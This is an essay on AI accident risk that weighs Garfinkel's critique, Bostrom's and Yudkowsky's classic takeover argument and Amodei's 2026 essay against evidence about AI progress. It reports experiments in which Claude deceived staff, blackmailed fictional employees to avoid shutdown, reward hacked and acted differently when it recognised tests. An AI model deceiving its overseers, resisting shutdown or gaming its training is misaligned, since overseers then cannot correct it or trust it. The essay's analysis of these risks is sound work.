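# The case for taking AI accident risk seriously, and how far it depends on specific arguments

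## What are the two claims, and where did they come from?

Concern about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests largely on two claims that people often conflate. The transformation claim is that AI is likely to change the world, for better or worse, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The accident claim is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that its developers and users did not intend. This is one way things could go badly, and the claim does not include an estimate of how likely it is.

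Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University, kept the two claims apart in his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He thought it very likely that AI would be among the most transformative technologies, but treated whether it might also cause a disastrous accident as a separate question. He explained what "transformative" might involve in a later interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. On his reading of the history, the shift to farming brought steeper hierarchies, more slavery, more disease and probably lower living standards, while industrialisation went with rising living standards and more democracy. So a change on this scale can leave the people who live through it better or worse off.

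Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose that over some decades AI systems take over most of the work in offices, laboratories and courts, and every one of them does what its makers built it to do. The transformation claim would then be true, but no accident would have happened. There could still be other harms, since, as Garfinkel pointed out, people whose labour no longer has much economic value could lose income and political representation.

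A military case from the same interview goes the other way. Autonomous weapons that can open fire on their own might use force by accident, and if the other side's systems respond automatically, the crisis could escalate before any human can step in. Between nuclear powers that could end in a catastrophe nobody wanted. The weapons would have to be advanced in their own line, but farming, medicine and office work could stay much as they are. (Garfinkel brought up the case as an example of political instability, and it is partly that. What sets it off, though, is a system firing when nobody meant it to.)

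### Accidents, misuse and structural harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. Much later writing relies on this definition. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies. If its reward depends on finding no mess, it might disable its own vision. This last case is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing the task that the measure stands for.

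Misuse is different because somebody intends the harm, or at least uses the system unethically. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the examples of faked video for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs. It also argues that accident and misuse leave out structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people compete. Its historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent but contested interpretation, this helped to bring the war about, although the trains ran as intended. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence without malfunctioning or being misused. If it made missiles and submarines much easier to track, a state might fear that it could no longer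 retaliate after a first strike, and so feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis.

An event can belong under more than one of these headings. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had turned that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The death was an accident because nobody intended it, but competition contributed a good deal to it.

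Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the word "accident" absolves developers by suggesting that a harm was unpredictable when they had failed to take an obvious risk seriously. Several researchers replied under his post that the word doesn't suggest this in ordinary usage. Steven Byrnes pointed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the official commission used the word and still assigned plenty of blame, and Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They seem right about the language, though Krueger's worry that the word draws attention away from incentives is fair. In the accident claim, "accident" means only that nobody intended the outcome, so it covers negligence and ignored warnings. It also covers a case that Rob Bensinger raised in the same discussion, in which someone builds an AI system in order to become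 a dictator and then fails to control it, so that the builder's bad intentions no longer determine what happens.

Misalignment is a narrower idea, a mismatch between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) correspondingly describes alignment as a fit between the system's goals and what its designers intended. Accidents can happen without misalignment. The robot with the wet mop may have had the right objective but too little experience with electricity. The robot that blinds itself has the wrong objective, and more training would only make it better at pursuing that objective.

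An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind can leave survivors. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a false utopia that looks desirable to us now but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to a flourishing life. The accident claim is broader, since a failure that killed a million people would satisfy it without coming close to an existential catastrophe. Much confusion comes from switching between the two claims.

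### Three levels of argument

The arguments in this area rely to different degrees on assumptions about how the future will go. The argument for the transformation claim is the most general. Whatever people can do with their brains, a machine could in principle do as well. If machines eventually do most of the work that people do now, the world will be very different. This argument depends very little on how the machines work or who owns them. It also gives little guidance on what to do. Garfinkel accepted the claim but doubted that it gives anyone leverage, meaning the ability to change the long-run outcome in a way that is foreseeably good.

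The general accident argument assumes somewhat more. AI systems already fail in unintended ways, and such failures will do more harm as systems gain power and responsibility. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel gave the examples of self-driving car crashes and software for parole decisions that turned out to harm some communities more than others. The argument does not depend on any single account of how a much more serious failure would happen.

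Specific arguments supply such a story. The best known is the classic argument, in which one system leaps far ahead of all others and pursues a harmful goal. Adamczewski, who compared the arguments while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined a focus on misalignment, the assumption of a sudden jump in capabilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Other specific arguments keep only some of these features. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, for instance, dropped the sudden jump. In their version, misaligned systems spread gradually through the economy until human values no longer have much influence. Adamczewski found them undecided on whether the result would count as an existential catastrophe.

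A specific argument, if it holds, is more useful than a general one because people can use it to work out what to look for and where to intervene. But it also has more premises, so critics have more ways to refute it.

### The classic argument

The classic argument comes from essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and from *Superintelligence*. Its presentation varies from author to author. In outline, it goes like this:

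1. At some point researchers build an AI system that is about as capable as a person.
2. Soon afterwards there is a discontinuity, a jump in AI capabilities far larger than earlier progress would lead one to expect, because the system can run on much more computing power or rewrite its own code, and each improvement makes it better at improving itself.
3. The resulting system pursues some goal, and its intelligence is no guarantee of a good one, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
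4. Most goals that developers might give it differ from what they really want in ways that are hard to see beforehand.
5. Very different goals make the same means useful, such as resources, self-preservation and power (instrumental convergence), so the system has reason to behave well while it is weak and to act against people once it is strong enough (the treacherous turn).
6. By then it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition, and the result is an existential catastrophe.

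Critics have gone after the jump in step 2 and the drive for power in step 5 in particular.

The standard illustration involves paperclips. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team might create such a system through a mistake in designing its goals, and it would then turn first the Earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In Garfinkel's retelling, a factory owner receives a superintelligent system and types in "maximize paperclip production". The system has a reason to seize wealth or political power, because more resources let it make more paperclips. It also has a reason to stop the people who notice and try to switch it off, because it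 can't make paperclips when it is off. This deliberately silly case is meant to show how a goal that looks harmless can have terrible consequences when a sufficiently capable agent pursues it, not to forecast what will happen.

Versions of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry differ on where the example came from. Some credit it to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and others to Yudkowsky alone, on a mailing list. Many readers take its lesson to be that people will give a machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the system one goal and its internal processes settle on a different one that looks completely arbitrary from outside. The difference matters for step 4. On the common reading, the difficulty is in stating what people want, and a machine that understood them well enough might overcome it. On Yudkowsky's reading,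 the system might not adopt even a perfectly stated goal.

### From Turing to Garfinkel

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the worry back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would replace humans as the dominant agents on the planet and recommended destroying all the machines. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. In it he expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's remark from the same year that even if people could keep the machines subservient, say by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species "should feel greatly humbled". These are passing remarks, and Turing did not explain how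 a catastrophe would happen.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to giving one. According to Muehlhauser, Good wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". He thought people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The passage contains both claims without separating them. Good (1966) called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. As Gizmodo noted, people who quote the line often leave out the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1970 he had seen that a power switch might not be much protection, since the machine could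 recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

Sustained argument about the risk began around 2000. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, separated the question of how to create a mind from the question of whether creating it would benefit the world. Yudkowsky (2006) made the accident claim in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. Few people would push a button they knew would destroy the world, he argued, but someone might well push it if they were confident it did something else. He thought the obvious path to catastrophe was mistakenly believing that an AI system would be friendly. He added that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the subject to cite. Bostrom's short 2003 paper already contained many elements of the classic argument, including a final stage of development that might take days rather than years and a first superintelligence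 without rivals. In 2014, *Superintelligence* developed this one picture of the risk over more than a hundred pages.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed two years later, in a quite different tone. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They used examples involving household objects such as vases and mops, and listed problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. But they expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems grew more capable and took on more important functions in society.

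Garfinkel gave his talk in 2018 at a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a leading funder in the movement, aimed only about 5% of its grants at risks from AI, but prominent career advisers were recommending the field and quite a few people were considering a move into it. Garfinkel asked whether the published arguments supported that much attention and concluded that they were "not decisive". The case for existential accidents still came mostly from one book and one author's essays, most of it older than the recent rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and hardly any sceptical experts had gone through it point by point. He still thought that work on AI safety and governance compared well with most other ways of trying to improve the long-run future, partly because so few people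 were doing it, and he was not telling people to leave the field.

Garfinkel also warned his listeners about justification drift, in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while the reasons it gives for that interest change. He described this as a possible sign of motivated reasoning and a reason to look more closely.

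## If AI will transform the world, does it follow that its risks deserve priority?

If AI is going to change the world as much as farming did, it seems to follow that people should be working on its risks. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel reconstructed the reasoning behind this thought, roughly as follows:

1. The long-run future matters most, so an effect that reaches later generations usually counts for more than one that stops with the present generation.
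2. Technology is likely to make the future very different from today, as it has made today very different from a thousand years ago.
3. AI stands out as a technology likely to bring especially large changes.
4. So working on AI is a good way to influence the long-run future.

He largely accepted the three premises but denied that step 4 follows from them. (Step 1 is a contested moral view, which philosophers call longtermism, but little here depends on it, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would also kill or harm people who are already alive.)

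### Importance and leverage

Technologies such as electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel changed the world, but it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early on that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. Garfinkel asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialization to go well for people living today. It isn't clear that he could have done much. Someone at the beginning of agriculture, around 10,000 BC, could have done even less.

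In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he considered what a well-meaning person in the eighteenth century might have tried to do. They could have helped inventions to spread, on the view that faster growth has good long-run effects, or tried to influence which countries industrialised first. England became dominant by industrialising first, but two centuries later it had lost much of that dominance. The institutions of the time may also have been too hard for any one person, or even a large organisation, to change.

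So leverage takes more than importance. The outcome has to be able to go either way, it has to last, and people have to know in advance which way is better. The expected value of a year's work is roughly the size of the stakes multiplied by how much the work changes the probability of a good outcome. Suppose AI matters ten times as much to the future as some other problem, but a year's work on AI changes the probability by only a hundredth as much. Then a year's work on the other problem has ten times the expected value. If people can't tell which direction is good, the possible gains and losses roughly cancel, however large the stakes are.

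The research group AI Impacts has catalogued arguments of this kind. Its *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021; "x-risk" means existential risk) closes the gap by adding the premise that AI currently looks tractable to influence. This makes the argument more complete, but also heavily dependent on a premise that the entry asserts without support. One counterargument the entry lists is that ease of influence matters as much as the stakes and so needs a quantitative estimate. Another is that comparing stakes works well for dismissing trivial questions, such as which jam to buy, but much less well for ranking two large, vague causes like AI and better institutions.

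Defenders of the argument have mostly replied that AI is different from steam. One reader of Garfinkel's published talk pointed out that wheels had to be round to work, whereas developers could probably build powerful AI in many ways, and switching later would be difficult. Early choices might then matter a good deal. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher quoted by AI Impacts, guessed in 2019 that AI will develop faster than industry did, so that power will be more concentrated during the transition and the long-term effects will be easier to influence. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), a recent restatement of the argument, also treats speed as the main difference from the earlier revolutions. Qureshi, who writes for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the world could become unrecognisable within decades or less.

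Speed may not help, though. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, from August 2024, includes the opposing argument that people need time to make considered choices, so the faster events move, the less control they have. If a handful of companies hold most of the power, there are fewer people to persuade, but also less time to persuade them and less chance to correct a mistake. Ngo offered his view as a personal guess, and it seems fair to treat it as one.

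Another reader of the talk objected that nothing in the agricultural or industrial revolution threatened to kill everyone by accident, while AI might, and that safety research can make this less likely. That would give people leverage over the outcome, but the argument then depends on the claim about accidents as well as on AI's importance.

Timing also matters. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel imagined an ancient Greek who notices that certain eels give electric shocks. However important electricity was going to be, that person could not have influenced how the world electrified. But Garfinkel also saw advantages in starting early, since fewer people are involved and the issues may not be politicised yet. His best historical example was genetic engineering, where scientists discussed ethics and safety in the 1970s, well before the technology had large effects. Lempel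 thought some of the resulting norms had lasted, although they don't cover some experiments that many people now consider dangerous.

If the big changes come within a couple of decades, Garfinkel added, the technology will probably resemble the machine learning researchers already have. This point answers the example of 1780 better than any general claim that AI is special, because researchers in 2026 can run experiments on systems that may closely resemble the ones they worry about.

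### Large impacts and large risks

A shorter version of the argument leaves out the question of influence and addresses only danger. As AI Impacts presents it, AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The page illustrates this with replicas of Columbus's ships, presumably because his voyage affected so many aspects of life, in some cases catastrophically.

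AI Impacts itself lists the obvious objection that the world would be very different if people stopped producing electricity, yet few people consider power companies an existential risk. "AI", like "electricity", names a large bundle of things, and any large enough bundle looks important. A second objection is that tiny events can also have enormous effects, as when a butterfly's wingbeat changes the weather weeks later. If the potential for enormous effects were enough to make something a priority, ordinary actions such as leaving the house might also count as serious risks.

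The butterfly objection is less serious, because nobody can predict whether a wingbeat will help or harm, whereas people can at least study what AI systems do. The electricity objection is harder to answer. A large impact is close to necessary for a large risk, since something that changes very little is unlikely to destroy civilisation, but it is nowhere near sufficient.

The argument from importance establishes that AI is worth investigating, since AI could take over most human work and some large transitions have gone badly for the people living through them. But it doesn't establish that AI's risks are more pressing than the alternatives. Garfinkel thought one could put a rough lower limit on the danger from nuclear war. Such a war is plausible within the next century, and he found it difficult to be more than 99% confident that humanity would recover from one. If the chance of war were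 one in ten, the chance of a permanent disaster would be at least one in a thousand. He didn't think anyone could give a similarly confident lower limit for AI.

### Political instability

One way to supply the missing step is to argue that AI could lead to a ruinous war or the collapse of important institutions, even if AI systems do only what their makers want. Countries already compete for AI's economic and military benefits. As those benefits grow, the balance of power may shift, new weapons may favour attack over defence, and governments may misread what their rivals are doing. Unemployment and inequality could weaken governments from the inside, and small groups could gain the means to do a lot of damage.

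Garfinkel found many of these concerns plausible and thought they deserved far more research, but he had two reservations. First, so few people had studied the question that nobody really knew whether AI would be destabilising. Second, for someone concerned with the very long run, a risk needs to have lasting effects to be a priority, and a war that was medium-sized by historical standards would be horrific but might leave no trace many generations later. He admitted that this was a rather callous way to look at it.

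As he told Lempel and colleagues, nuclear weapons do make a permanent effect more plausible than it was for earlier wars. But another difficulty came up in the same conversation, which is that even if AI raises the risk of war, working on AI might not be the best way to reduce that risk. Hypersonic missiles, which are fast and hard to shoot down, could be just as destabilising over the next couple of decades. Relations between the United States and China, or the choice of a particular leader, might matter more than any weapon. Someone mainly worried about a great-power war could reasonably go into foreign policy and hardly think about AI.

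(Asked whether he had seen justification drift in practice, Garfinkel gave himself as an example. Existential accidents had first drawn him to the subject, and by 2018 he was putting relatively more weight on instability. He thought the shift might be sensible but still counted it as a warning sign.)

### Lock-in

The other route is lock-in, where some decision about AI becomes permanent. Some past decisions and events have had long-lasting effects. Americans still live under a separation of powers that the framers of their constitution deliberately chose, and the outcome of the Second World War shaped international politics for decades. People might also settle on a way of designing AI systems, or a set of rules for governing them, and then find that choice very hard to change.

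Garfinkel doubted that history offers much support for this. A few major religions have carried choices forward for thousands of years, but examples that last even for centuries are rare, and people have even more rarely known at the time which choice would turn out well. Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for thousands of years but has little influence on the world now. It is also hard to know what to lock in, because an arrangement that suits the present might work poorly once circumstances change.

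AI could make lock-in easier. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel described a long-run future in which people hand over most economic and political decisions to machines, and so write their values and institutions into software. Code might be much harder to change than a constitution. One reader of the talk wondered why a superhuman system would fix values any more firmly than human brains do. A possible answer is that human rulers die and depend on other people's cooperation, while the owners of a program can copy it and keep it running. Garfinkel shared the intuition that a point of no return is fairly plausible over a very long time span. He did not expect one soon, and he thought people today could do little to influence a handover that took a thousand years.

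Lock-in can also be deliberate. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post introducing work by 80,000 Hours, describes disagreements among people who worry about such concentration. Some expect a company head or a head of state to seize power deliberately, while others think economic forces could empower a few people who weren't aiming for it. The AI systems might work properly in both cases.

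Either instability or lock-in could therefore justify giving AI priority, even for someone who rejects the accident claim altogether. But reducing these risks requires different work from preventing accidents. Making a system do what its owner intends does not protect against an owner who intends to rule the world, and might even help them.

### The transformation claim in late 2026

So far both sides have assumed that AI will transform the world, and the evidence for this is much stronger than it was in 2018. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is nearly six doublings in 29 months. (METR later corrected the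 values for recent models downward by up to 20%, which barely affects the trend.) In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch added in September 2026. Both measures show rapid, sustained progress, but neither covers what happens when people use these systems in a business, where tasks are messier and other people have to act on the results.

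Software is the best place to look for that, since programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their use of AI tools, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar ones. Commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by a cumulative 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by a cumulative 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

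Their explanation is that human work further along the chain holds everything up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number says how easily one can stand in for the other, and a value so far below 1 means that extra AI effort is not much use without extra human effort to go with it. A textbook production function shows how strong the limit could be. With that elasticity and equal weights on AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, output is

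*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is also 1. If *A* then grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, *Y* never rises above the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so unlimited AI effort would raise output by about a quarter. The equal weights are illustrative and are not an estimate from the study.

Whether this counts against the transformation claim depends on how long people keep doing the human steps. The estimate is for tools that wrote code while people still did much of the reviewing and decided what to ship. *H* stops being a limit if AI systems learn to do those things too, but it could remain one for a long time if they don't, or if customers and managers won't let them.

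Adoption elsewhere has been gradual. The share of US firms that reported using AI on the same Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). This fits the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that new technology spreads slowly even when it works. But a rise of four percentage points in eight months is not slow compared with the adoption of the steam engine.

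Many forecasters also expect a longer wait than the capability trends might suggest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined demandingly as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then. Together, these imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has separately said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so these dates may be too late.

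The transformation claim does not specify when the change will come, so it is compatible with a date of 2050. Even then, the whole transition would fall within the working lives of people now starting their careers. Farming, by comparison, took thousands of years to spread. Qureshi argues that society could change radically without an explosion in measured economic growth, and expects change to speed up once AI systems do much of the research on AI. The second point is more speculative. On the evidence of 2026, a transformation over some decades looks likely, while one within a few years would require the human bottlenecks to ease much faster than they have so far.

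### How neglected is the work?

In 2018, Garfinkel gave neglect as one reason to work on AI. He estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on technical safety or governance with the very long term in mind. With so few people in the area, even a weak argument for it could justify one more person joining.

By February 2026, Qureshi estimated that "only a few thousand people" were focused on the most important challenges from AI. The two counts aren't fully comparable because Garfinkel's was limited to people with a very long-term outlook, and many academics do relevant research without calling it safety. Still, the workforce has probably grown at least twentyfold.

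How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns fall as people join. A common simplifying assumption is that the total achieved grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so the value of the next person is inversely proportional to that number. Going from 100 people to 3,000 would then make an extra person one-thirtieth as valuable. That is probably too pessimistic, because researchers now have capable systems to test and governments that want advice, and each person may get more done than in 2018. But it would be odd to keep using the premise without accounting for the growth in numbers.

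AI safety work is still small compared with the effort to build AI. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* (2026), citing Carnegie China research, reports 25,677 different authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025, up from 9,617 in 2022. This count covers one conference in one year, and some of those authors work on safety. Qureshi also considers a few thousand people far fewer than the number working on climate change.

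Concern about AI risk is no longer rare. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in November in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This doesn't show that the field has enough people, because researchers can want a slowdown without working on the problem. But it does mean that the case for joining now has to rest on what an extra person could get done, and much less on the worry that nobody else has noticed.

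## What is the simplest argument that powerful AI could cause a catastrophic accident?

The importance of AI doesn't show that it is dangerous, so the accident claim needs an argument of its own. The general accident argument has the fewest assumptions. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. AI systems already behave in ways that their developers and users did not intend.
2. AI systems will become more capable, act with less supervision and take on more important work.
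3. The harm that a failure can do grows with the system's capability, autonomy and responsibility.
4. So a future failure could be catastrophic.

This does not require a sudden jump in capabilities, a single dominant system or a drive for power, and the failures don't have to be similar.

After going through his objections to the classic argument, Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues in an interview published in 2020 that his remaining concern about existential accidents came down to this simple argument. He reasoned that people know of some safety problems, that advanced systems will probably be extremely powerful, and that "maybe the danger scales up in some way". He didn't think his views would change much if nothing in *Superintelligence* turned out to be worth keeping. His "maybe" applies to step 3, the weakest step in the argument.

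### Amodei's version

The most detailed recent version of this argument is in Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the question is whether it would.

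Amodei rejects two opposite answers. The first is that AI systems will do what people train them to do, and are no more likely to go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner. He replies that companies do try to train obedient systems, but researchers have seen models flatter and deceive users, attempt blackmail, and cheat by hacking their software environments. The second is that training will inevitably produce a drive for power, because a model that practises a huge variety of tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them and will apply that lesson in the real world (a version of instrumental convergence). Amodei thinks people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In Anthropic's experience, models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. They pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they are first trained on. Later training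 mostly selects among these, and can teach a model how to go about a task as well as what to achieve.

He does accept a position close to the general accident argument. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and later perhaps for everyone. He thinks the argument doesn't need a "specific narrow story" of how the disaster happens. The combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is plausible, and he thinks it is enough for existential danger.

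He still gives several stories as illustrations. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. Training might give it something like a paranoid or violent personality. Or it might be power-hungry by temperament, rather than because it has worked out that power is useful. Each story sounds far-fetched, but preventing one would do little to prevent the others.

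Anthropic has seen milder misbehaviour in its own experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived employees and undermined their instructions. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button, and other companies' models often did the same. In a third experiment, researchers told Claude not to reward hack but trained it on tasks where it could. After it cheated, it behaved destructively in other ways too, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by inviting Claude to reward hack, explaining that this would help researchers understand their training environments.

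Some critics say that experiments like these entrap the model by creating a situation where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers recognise only in retrospect, and that the reward-hacking experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. This seems a good answer for that experiment but a weaker one for the blackmail experiment, which used an invented scenario.

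Amodei also doubts two obvious safeguards, testing before release and a balance of power between many AI systems. Tests may miss misalignment, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of them. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it no longer identified its situation as a test, it behaved worse. A balance of power might fail because companies train their systems in similar ways, perhaps starting from only a few base models, so many could go wrong together. In a 2020 question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said that if most advanced systems were badly misaligned, he wouldn't count on them to balance each other out, any more than endangered gorillas should count on wars between human communities to protect them.

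Amodei's main addition to the general argument is coherence, meaning that a system could pursue a harmful aim for weeks and adapt when people got in its way. Such a system could do far more damage than most software failures, which stop by themselves or are stopped when somebody notices. This assumption is fairly specific but plausible, because companies are trying to build systems that can complete long tasks. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability" but gives no figure, and he warns early on that he doesn't mean to suggest that it is even likely.

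### Replies from people who are more worried

The more worried people who replied mostly defended what Amodei had rejected. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, argued that power is useful in general, as markets, biology and computer security show. The commenter added that current models may show little drive for power because they aren't yet very powerful, and that if one company builds a capable system without such a drive, someone else can probably build a stronger one that has it. Another reader answered that an incentive need not be the strongest influence on behaviour. A programming system might infer that taking over the world would help it finish a piece of software, and still write the software because its training shaped it to do that.

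In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the description of a system with a single goal a straw man. He argued that power is useful to a system whether it has one goal or many, and especially if it is unsure what its final goal will be. He quoted Yudkowsky, who explained that the paperclip story has one goal because that makes it easier to tell, and that a superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples would produce the same result.

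They seem right that the number of goals doesn't matter. But Amodei also observed that training can teach a model how to carry out its work, which doesn't depend on the number of goals. Mowshowitz answers by predicting that sufficiently advanced systems will "get over" their psychological complexity and act more or less optimally. He could be right, but experiments on current models can't settle it.

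Mowshowitz accepted the more moderate argument, calling Amodei's claim that powerful AI could get out of control "extremely modest and obvious". So people can disagree sharply about power-seeking and still accept the general accident argument.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, include three arguments that are nearly as general but give more detail about why things might go wrong. One concerns "black boxes", systems whose inner workings people don't understand. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) explain in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* that people have mostly developed technology by understanding the relevant mechanisms, whereas developers create AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it behaves as they want. Because they don't design the mechanisms inside it, they don't understand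 them. According to the argument, such systems are more likely to have unwanted effects, and if the systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

An obvious objection is that people have often managed without such understanding. Drug development involves a lot of trial and error, and AI Impacts adds that people have used and improved many biological products without knowing in depth how they worked. Grace and Young reply that medicine proceeds cautiously for this reason, and that AI systems are arguably less well understood. AI companies also run trials, but an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested.

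As of 2026, researchers understand some of the mechanisms inside AI models. Amodei reports that Anthropic can identify tens of millions of "features" inside Claude that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can trace the steps by which the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers are still far from being able to predict what a model will do in a new situation.

A more serious objection, which Grace and colleagues list themselves, is that the argument does not address how large the failures would be. It gives a reason to expect more failures from AI than from better-understood technologies, but those failures could all be small. It therefore supports step 1 of the general argument much better than step 3.

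### A second species

Another argument starts from humans' dominance over other animals. If humans dominate because they are more intelligent, something more intelligent than humans could come to dominate them. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes several versions, including computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" and philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Carlsmith considers the argument very far from airtight, but often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

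The best-known objection to the analogy with humans and gorillas is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise questions whether more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones extinct. One reply is that elephants and beetles rarely want the same things, whereas humans and gorillas often need the same land, and humans usually get it. If so, the analogy holds only if AI systems want something that people also want, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

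Katja Grace also objected, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), that individual intelligence may not be what made humans powerful. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to knowledge that other people accumulated and to institutions that let huge numbers of people work together. Even within a modern society, one exceptional mind doesn't achieve very much alone. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

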